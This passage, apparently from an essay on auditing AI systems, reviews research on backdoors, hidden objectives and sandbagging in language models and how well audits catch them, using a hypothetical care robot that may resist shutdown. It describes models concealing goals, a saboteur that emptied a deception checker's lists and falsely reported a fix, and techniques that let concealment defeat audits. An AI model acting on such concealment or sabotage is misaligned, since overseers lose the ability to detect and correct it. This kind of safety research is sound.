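In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They were concerned about models that strangers have altered and shared. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. That person could have added a backdoor at the same time.

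The researchers built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's sleeper-agent work and pushed the models' activity along it to try to switch off the backdoor. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor in every model in a family without breaking some of them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a model wouldn't know the trigger.

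The probe result is not very surprising, because activity can accompany a behaviour without causing it. The experiment also showed that testers can easily miss side effects. Multiple-choice tests sometimes failed to reveal that steering had damaged the models' written answers. Similarly, a steered care robot might still choose the right medicine from a list but become clumsier at handing it over.

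### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The evidence for all these treatments comes from experiments, which can't guarantee that a treatment will work on the next backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a guarantee is possible in some simple cases, even for backdoors that no practical inspection could detect. They compare this kind of defense to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

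Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers correctly for 85% of inputs, with the wrong answers scattered at random. To add x and y, you choose a random number u and ask the program for three calculations:

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 99 and then start again at 0. To add 27 and 45 using the random number u = 60, the program calculates 27 + 60 = 87, then 45 − 60 = 85, then 87 + 85 = 72. Each calculation has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. If somebody had planted a wrong answer for 27 + 45, it would almost never matter, because the program would hardly ever calculate that sum directly.

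Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to some machine-learning models. Suppose the right motor setting for lifting a load rises in a straight line, and the model gives 70 for 30 kilograms and 90 for 40. The line through those points gives 50 for 20 kilograms, even if an attacker has planted a setting of 0 at exactly that load. The full method, which needs no access to the model's internal weights, picks its points at random while keeping them typical of ordinary inputs, repeats the calculation many times and takes the middle answer.

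The guarantee holds only if the model is already accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the designer can check with a modest random sample. The correct answers must also follow a suitably simple rule, such as a straight line, a polynomial (a formula built from powers of the inputs) or a shallow decision tree. The designer has to know from the task itself that the rule is this simple, since the model's answers aren't reliable evidence of it.

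The robot's controller doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody knows a simple formula for what a robot should do when a frightened person calls out from the stairs. Even if the right answers followed a linear formula, the basic method would magnify errors as the number of inputs grew. With n inputs, the model's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the designer can accept. For a camera image made of a million numbers, that means 20 million times smaller. The method might suit a small component that converts a measured load into a motor setting, but it can't clean the whole controller.

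### What quiet behaviour means after retraining

Retraining is still worth doing. If the robot stalls at shutdown, the designer can train it on examples of powering down promptly, including some with dishes still in the sink, which could reduce a real danger to its owner. For a planted stop, the designer can try the second-backdoor method on a copy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the designer's care recordings might also weaken a planted command, but the results for this kind of training give little reason to rely on it.

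Suppose the retrained robot then powers down promptly in 3,000 trials. The aversion may be gone, or it may be hidden under a new habit, as the backdoor was under the pirate style. The robot may also now stall only in situations that the trials didn't include. A robot that recognised the trials as tests could also power down promptly in every trial. The trials would provide even less evidence about how the robot would respond to a planted phrase that nobody has spoken.

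Work on unlearning gives the designer more reason for caution. Some of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seem to hide knowledge behind something like a backdoor. Kane and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a few steps of fine-tuning brought back behaviour that unlearning had supposedly removed.

The designer can use that weakness as a test. They could take a copy of the retrained robot and a comparable controller that has never stalled, and train both on a few blatant examples of stalling, letting only a small share of each one's weights change. If the retrained robot starts stalling much faster than the other controller, the retraining probably left some of the tendency behind. The designer should also train another copy of the robot on unrelated care work and repeat the shutdown trials, because a routine update could undo the retraining just as ordinary speech undid the pirate training.

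The designer can test how well further training removes hidden commands by trying it on a command planted for the purpose. One engineer could plant a stop phrase in ten copies of the controller, using a different training method for each, while a colleague who doesn't know the phrase tries to remove it with further training. If the phrase still works in three of the copies, the designer should expect further training to miss some real commands too. Even removing it from all ten would not prove that the robot has no hidden commands, because an attacker may have used a method that the engineers didn't try.

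The designer should save a copy of the original controller and finish inspecting it before attempting a cure. Retraining can destroy evidence of who planted a command or which data produced an aversion. It also changes the weights, so the designer has to repeat the earlier safety tests on the retrained robot, including those unrelated to stopping.

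## How well audits find behaviour planted on purpose

Every check so far can miss something, and the designer needs to know how often. The most direct way to find out is a blind trial, which researchers call an auditing game. One group gives a model a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first group knows what it planted, it can see what the auditors missed, which isn't possible in an ordinary audit.

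A good trial also includes some models with nothing hidden in them. An auditor who calls every model suspicious will catch every planted stop command, but the designer will learn nothing from the result.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes the best-known trial, in which Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. The language model had read invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and to hide its reason for doing so. It also exploited some biases that it had read about but never practised exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general aim as well as a set of habits.

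Four teams investigated the model, knowing nothing about the objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. One such prompt asks the model to write the user's next message, which can bypass training that taught the model to hide information only when it writes as the assistant.

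This result favours giving auditors full access, but only one team worked without it, and all four examined the same model. The winners also had help that the designer might lack. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic had trained its autoencoder on the invented documents, which made it more likely to pick up ideas from them.

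The replication used a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and its hidden preferences were harder to elicit. In Anthropic's game, having the model write the user's messages revealed something about the preferences in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of a misbehaving assistant did so in 11.4%. Both rates fell to almost zero in the replication. An ordinary autoencoder still found one feature that became active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The feature could have suggested that these behaviours had a common cause, but it also responded to chemistry, and nobody ran a blind trial to see whether auditors would have understood it.

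People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by giving the original game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early idea, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the network and searching the training data were essential. However, the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

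### AuditBench

Testing auditors on a single model gives little evidence of how they would do with other behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench*, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. The behaviours include always flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and withholding information from users who might harm animals.

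Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it by training models on either example conversations or documents describing a fictional AI that behaved that way. They then trained every model not to confess, and for half of them the training also penalised confessions directly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on conversations originally confessed in reply to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents in reply to about 51%. The stricter training cut these rates to about 1% and 2%.

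An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from 2025, so a newer agent might do better. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because a designer given ten guesses about a robot would still have to work out which one was right.

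| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

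In text completion, the model continues plain text outside any conversation. The helper model writes many different prompts and runs them all. Without a helper, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

The training method affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stricter training. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, whichever way they had learned to hide it. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

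The overall figure of 58% therefore covers both very easy and very hard models. A robot would more likely learn to freeze at "blue teapot" from examples of freezing than from documents about robots that freeze, so its designer should expect results closer to those for the harder models.

Inspecting the network helped less here than in the 2025 game. On the easiest group of models, the five tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the 2025 teams were human and also had the training data.

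### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues tested some tools separately and found that even when a tool produced good evidence, the agent's guesses often did not become more accurate.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could use text completion without a helper, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway, which put no pressure on the model to reveal anything.

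Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised by itself. Petri still helped with some behaviours, such as giving in to mistaken users, which the agent recognised in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. But the agent's successes with the animal-welfare models fell from 60 to 37. A designer who already suspects a fear of shutdown could likewise spend the whole audit on that fear and miss the planted phrase.

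The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

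The agent sometimes did very well when it followed up a clue. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but behaved normally with everyone else. When a helper supplied prompts asking the model to write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different users and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

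### Training a model to describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to reveal planted behaviours by making a model better at describing itself. They gave hundreds of copies of one model different known behaviours, then trained a small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own. They could then attach the same weights to a copy with an unknown behaviour and ask what was unusual about it.

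With this tool, an agent succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper now gives 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the improvement may be slight. Self-reports from the replicated model from the 2025 game mentioned 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with two without the extra weights. They never mentioned the aim of scoring well, which tied the preferences together.

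The reports can also leave out the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that would answer harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. For seven of the nine models, at least one self-report revealed that the model would answer harmful requests, but none revealed the cipher.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the earlier method missed some planted behaviours completely and consistently named wrong ones instead. Their version, which uses the suspect model's fine-tuning data, gave some sign of all seven behaviours they tried and roughly halved the rate of false reports. The designer could use it to check the effects of the care recordings, but would need the seller's data to check the seller's training. Neither method would work directly on a controller that can't write sentences.

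### The saboteur trial

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help develop later ones, so a model with a hidden goal of harming the company could do a lot of damage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would detect such a model. They prepared five models, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage from auditors.

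In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked other AI systems for deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. The saboteur stopped the crashes by emptying the program's lists of things to look for, then reported that it had fixed the program.

The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

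The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor had found clear evidence against the other two, and nearly always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it combined the results. Suppose that 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for suspicious behaviour and would otherwise have scored 3, like the rest. The average rises only from 3 to about 3.07. The harmless models also behaved erratically at times, so a difference that small would not have stood out. The written report also left out several of the worst examples.

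Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and scores for bizarre behaviour were particularly useful. The designer should likewise look at the robot's strangest stops in testing one by one, because a robot that froze during 20 of 2,100 lifts would have a good average and still be dangerous.

Bowman's result is encouraging, but the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, since an auditor with that rate would catch three saboteurs out of three about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to find, and a model that recognised the audit as a test might have behaved well throughout.

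### A secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reported a trial with a much narrower behaviour. The models secretly favoured one politician and encouraged users who already held extreme views that would help that politician to act on them. They did this in about 70% of suitable test conversations and almost never when the user favoured a different politician.

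The researchers varied how much the auditors knew. The least informed knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. Others also knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty, and some of these knew what sort of conversation would bring it out. None of them detected anything with the five fixed prompting techniques, which included asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer. Each technique was tried 30 times on each model.

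Detection rose only slightly once the auditors knew who the favoured politician was. The table gives the rates for the three main models.

| Technique, once auditors knew who was favoured | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Completing plain text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Writing the user's messages too | 10% | 0% | 7% |
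| Starting the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting its private reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so 17% is five successes and the differences between the models mean little. Petri's scores also couldn't reliably distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones at this stage.

Petri did better when the auditors knew both the politician and the kind of conversation, bringing out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest ordinary model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. The auditors therefore had to try other politicians to check that a model's behaviour depended on the name.

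The designer could use a similar comparison to check for loyalty to one pharmacy chain. Testing ten chains with 20 kinds of request, and 20 conversations for each combination, would take 4,000 conversations. The test would miss loyalty to another kind of company, such as a wheelchair maker.

Screening the training data worked better. For three versions of the model, Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying 100 random training examples looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven examples with the top rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three was. Even one planted example would give a careful auditor a reason to investigate.

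This worked partly because the planted examples were common and obviously alarming. If they make up 3% of the data, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one about 96% of the time. A sample that small would almost certainly miss the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could write examples that look harmless.

### The UK trial on hidden ability

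A model can also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a 2025 trial in which one team prepared five models. Some sandbagged on certain tests, while the rest had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours, when guessing would get two or three right on average. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Reading transcripts and questioning the models helped little. Probes of internal activity did better, but the models' odd habits set off false alarms, which made the auditors doubt the probes' correct results too.

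The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This time they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Likewise, if a little extra training made the robot better at lifting, the designer could not tell from that alone whether it had been holding back or had just learned.

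Shenoy and colleagues later tried their self-report method on the sandbagging models. The reports mentioned some kind of deliberate underperformance 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. An auditor could not safely conclude much from such a report by an unknown model.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the auditors knew | What they could examine | Did the model hide it? | Result |
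|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | Nothing about the objective | Weights and training data for three teams, messages only for the fourth | Yes | Three of four teams found it |
| AuditBench | That there was one hidden behaviour | Messages, plus one extra tool | Yes | 22% to 58% of runs, depending on the tool |
| Saboteur trial | That some models might be sabotaging Anthropic | Automated test transcripts and reports | No | All five models classified correctly |
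| Secret loyalty | Varied | Messages only | Yes, outside narrow conditions | 0% with fixed prompts, then up to 17% once auditors knew who was favoured |
| UK trial | That some models might be hiding ability | Transcripts and internal activity, then further training | Yes | One of five classified correctly, then two of five |

Concealment seems to make a large difference. The only trial with a perfect score was one in which the models did not try to hide. Knowing what to look for also helped. Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage of one company, but the designer might not think to check for loyalty to a wheelchair maker.

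It is harder to judge what access auditors need. The 2025 game and the secret-loyalty study both suggest that auditors should see the training data. The evidence for inspecting the network is more mixed, since it helped greatly in the 2025 game but only on the easier models in AuditBench. These trials differed in too many ways to separate the effects properly.

The table also doesn't show that only some of the trials tested for false alarms. Every AuditBench model had something to find, so an agent lost nothing by being suspicious. The saboteur and UK trials included harmless models, and the UK auditors wrongly accused every harmless model they were given. A real robot will probably have no planted command, so an auditor who performs well only when there is something to find could waste months of the designer's time.

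### Do planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones?

These success rates help the designer only if hidden behaviour in a real robot resembles that in a test model. Some researchers think the test models are too easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, whereas a trait that emerges over long training may be spread more widely.

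*The model organism lottery* (2026) tests part of this idea. The researchers made 54 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever military matters came up. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that it showed up about equally often. Even so, the quirks varied widely in how easily tools could find them in the network, and the planting methods that made one quirk easy to find did not always do the same for another.

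A quirk was often harder to find when it was mixed into a model's normal training, as less than 2.5% of the data, than when it was added afterwards. For two of the four tools, the mixed-in version was essentially the hardest or second-hardest to read for every quirk. Most test models are given their planted behaviour after normal training, so tests on them may overstate how well these tools work. However, the models in this study had only about a billion weights, and the researchers caution against drawing conclusions from any single model.

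Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that reveal it. Some of AuditBench's smaller models, trained on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, mentioned it unprompted. Asked to continue "Imagine a world", one began discussing PRISM-4's lack of transparency. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its maker. A real model with a hidden goal would be unlikely to give such obvious clues.

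Replies to that post disagree about how serious the damage is. One of AuditBench's creators pointed out that its main results came from the larger Llama models, and that the smaller ones had been trained in an unusual format. Another commenter thought models trained to behave oddly would naturally score lower on some tests. But independent researchers reported that many other public test models also leak training text. They said a tool built to find such leaks raised an agent's average success on AuditBench to 73%. If so, high scores on these models may come partly from leaks that a real robot would not have.

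A more basic reason to expect test models to be easy is that researchers need to confirm that a test model misbehaves, so they make models whose misbehaviour they can catch. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* explains that this makes test models easier to catch from their behaviour than the models people are worried about. A tool that appears to read a hidden motive from the network may only be picking up misbehaviour that is visible without it.

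Some researchers, however, deliberately make test models harder to audit than any they expect to meet. *Three types of model organism* argues that if a method works on a model built to defeat it, it should also work on a real model that nobody designed that way. The AI Security Institute adds that a model which decided for itself to hide its ability would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and that this reasoning might give it away. The trained sandbaggers had no need to reason about it. But a test model that is hard for one method may be easier for another. For example, a model that is good at refusing to confess may still leak its training text.

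I think the trials are a better guide to the designer's first worry than to the second.

These trials are close to a test for a planted stop command, because a real attacker would also plant the behaviour on purpose, though perhaps more skilfully. An inherited fear of being switched off, by contrast, could develop gradually from novels, rewards and care recordings, leaving no clean copy of the controller from just before it appeared. Comparing a model with such a copy made the quirks in *The model organism lottery* much easier to find.

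Shenoy and colleagues' results suggest roughly how much harder it could be to find an older trait. When they added a behaviour to a model after training the self-report tool, 22% to 26% of the model's answers described it. When the behaviour was already in the original model, 8% to 10% did. An aversion that came with the seller's controller would be more like the second case.

The designer can make their own trial more realistic by having a colleague mix some of the planted behaviours into ordinary care training, leave several copies clean and give others harmless oddities. The auditors should not know how many copies contain a hidden command. The trial also needs to be fairly large. If the auditors find all of ten planted commands, the designer can be 95% confident only that they would find more than about 74% of similar commands. To raise that figure to 95%, the auditors would have to find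 all of 59 planted commands, which is slightly more than the number of models in AuditBench.

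## What no inspection can settle

Better tools would let auditors find more of what other people plant, but even the best tools would leave some gaps. Machines with different values can behave the same way, no general method can work out what every program will do, and a skilled attacker can build certain backdoors that no practical inspection will find. Each limit rests on assumptions, not all of which hold for the care robot.

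### Many values fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that even knowing exactly what a robot would do in every possible situation would not reveal its reward function, the scores it gives to different outcomes. For example, a reward function that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't change the robot's preferences. An observer can remove some of the ambiguity by changing the surroundings. If the robot always goes round the left side of the table, it may like the window on the left or dislike the rug on the right, and moving the rug would show which. But this works only if the robot always picks the best action for its goals, and real agents make mistakes.

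Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The planner p includes all of the agent's reasoning, good and bad. An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both p and the reward function R from it. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

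Suppose the owner tells the robot to switch off when it has no work left. It can return to its dock or rewash a clean cup, and it rewashes the cup. At least three combinations of goal and reasoning could explain this choice.

| What the robot values | Score for washing | Score for docking | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Washes the cup |
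| Switching off when told | 0 | 1 | Takes the lowest score by mistake | Washes the cup |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Washes the cup |

A robot like the one in the top row has something close to a fear of being switched off. The one below it wants to obey and gets every decision backwards, which sounds absurd, so an observer might hope to dismiss it by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Reversing all the scores and also reversing the planner takes only a few extra instructions, and the two changes cancel out:

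(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An explanation with exactly the wrong values is therefore about as simple as the right one.

The explanation from habit may be simpler than either. Any full explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the robot's behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else. A realistic explanation must also record which mistakes the robot makes, when, and how badly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this from human psychology but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and no simple theory of human error predicts a detail like that. Their result also assumes that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was a single character.

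### What extra assumptions and internal evidence add

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that try to learn what people want, but the same mathematics applies to people trying to learn what a machine wants. They point out that people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. People must therefore share beliefs about which goals are likely and what sensible behaviour looks like. The paper calls these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them.

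The shutdown tests relied on an assumption of this kind, that the robot chooses fairly sensibly. Without it, the robot's refusing to switch itself off more often than it refuses to switch off the lawnmower would not suggest a fear. The designer has good reason to make this assumption. The robot brings the right medicine and keeps away from the stairs, and it would be odd if its choices worked against its goals only when it was asked to switch itself off. A robot that wanted to spill every dose and failed every time would fit the same evidence, but the designer could reasonably ignore that possibility.

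Internal evidence helps too, because the theorem covers only behaviour, and two controllers can act identically but calculate their actions differently. If the robot stalls because of what being off would mean for its goals, changing how the network represents being switched off should affect the stalling, much as changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the numbers that Claude Opus 4.6 chose. If the stalling is a fixed habit, the change should make no difference. Some assumptions remain, because an inspector can't label a pattern "being off is bad" without knowing how the rest of the network uses it. In a network that picked the lowest score, the same pattern would mean the opposite.

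A designer with complete knowledge of a robot's behaviour could predict it perfectly without knowing its values. But its values matter when something changes. Suppose the seller improves the controller's reasoning and leaves its values alone. A robot that valued staying on would find better ways to avoid its dock, while one that had wanted to obey all along would start docking on time. The designer should therefore repeat the shutdown tests after every upgrade, even those unrelated to shutdown.

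### Rice's theorem

A designer checking for a planted stop command needs to know only what the robot would do, not why. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can answer such questions correctly for all programs. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It applies to whether a program cuts the motors on hearing "blue teapot", but not to whether the program has fewer than 1,000 lines, which depends on how it was written.

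The proof builds on an earlier one by Alan Turing, who showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will finish and finishes if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker would be wrong either way. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare this contradiction to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel, and an author who looks up their own book and then does the reverse.

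Now suppose somebody had a perfect detector for the "blue teapot" command. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new robot program with two steps:

1. Run A on i and ignore the result.
2. Once A has finished, listen for "blue teapot" and cut the motors on hearing it.

This robot program has the stop command only if A finishes on i. We could therefore use a perfect detector to work out whether A finishes, but Turing showed that no program can do that in every case, so a perfect detector cannot exist. The same construction works for other kinds of behaviour, including the good behaviour that interests Melo and colleagues.

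*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, and leaves open whether someone can judge a particular program. A checker can also avoid this limit by sometimes answering "don't know". A proof about the robot's stop program is therefore still possible.

### Why a neural network escapes only in principle

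A simple neural network has no loops, so it carries out a fixed number of steps and always finishes. Its input also has a fixed length. Melo and colleagues note that if this length is L bits, somebody could settle the question by checking all 2^L possible inputs.

A system that takes black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to check them all. A small colour photograph, 224 pixels on each side, takes up about 1.2 million bits, so the number of possible photographs has more than 360,000 digits.

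The robot's controller also runs over and over, and each movement changes what the camera sees next. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a preprint of the same work, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) warn that a network that always finishes can lose that guarantee once it runs inside a loop. They propose forcing the loop to end after a set number of steps. A real robot has limited memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle even without that limit, but a memory of M bits can be in 2^M different states.

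Melo and colleagues recommend building guarantees into a system from the start rather than hoping to check an arbitrary one later. One of their proposals is a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. The designer could put a short program between the controller and the motors to do this. During a lift, it would turn any stop request from the network into a slow lowering movement, unless somebody had pressed the red button. The designer could prove that it worked for every trigger phrase, known or unknown, without understanding the network. However, the filter would need a reliable way to tell when the robot was lifting somebody, and it would protect only against the failures that its rules described.

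In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that even a sound certificate covers only the system as it was when it was checked. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an impractical amount of computation. But the paper applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves, and concludes that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing can keep its certificate automatically. This restriction is manageable for the care robot, because the designer can freeze the weights between updates and check each new version before installing it. A robot that kept learning in its owner's home would be much harder to keep certified.

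### What formal verification can prove today

Formal verification tries to cover a whole set of inputs without testing them one at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the task as showing that, for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) has a property ψ:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true

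A verifier looks for a counterexample, and the property is proved if it can show that there is none.

One quick method works out the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons calculate x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If a neuron in the next layer adds them together, adding their ranges gives −4 to 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the safety rule allowed nothing above 3, this method would fail to prove that the network obeys the rule, even though it does. The method would still never certify a network that breaks the rule, and better methods keep track of how the neurons are related.

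When the ranges are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. A common kind of neuron, called a ReLU, outputs zero if its total is negative and otherwise passes the total on. Each ReLU may therefore need two cases, so 50 of them could need as many as 2^50, about a million billion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for such networks, which means it belongs to a large family of problems with no known method that is always fast. They also state that a verifier that always reaches an answer needs exponential time in the worst case. That was the usual view in June 2026, and one of the main reasons for it was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted that hypothesis in October. Neither refutation provides a fast way to verify networks, and whether any NP-complete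 problem has a method that is always fast is still an open question.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good picture of the state of the art. The competition set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The smallest networks had about 100 weights, and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. One of the small networks, with 275 weights, came from a problem about keeping a simulated drone stable.

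Size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. Some of the problems for the largest network let only a single pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were much harder to verify. The organisers of that part of the competition deliberately used tiny ones, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and asked only whether a change of 1/255 in each pixel value would alter the network's answer. A robot controller with billions of weights is tens of thousands of times larger than those transformers.

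*Veriphi* (2026) applied verification to a model with 105.8 million weights that plans air cargo for Airbus. The researchers tried to prove that the model's answers to ten planning problems would hold if the details of each problem changed by up to 5%, and they succeeded for four. Each proof covers only small changes to one problem, so a new problem would need its own proof.

Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers. The competition's organisers had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding could determine whether they were valid. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check the running code, including its rounding, and found that they could handle networks of at most about 64 to 512 neurons.

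Verifiers may improve quickly. Second place in the competition went to one that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. But even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to specify exactly what to prove, and for the robot that is the harder problem.

### Writing down the unwanted behaviour

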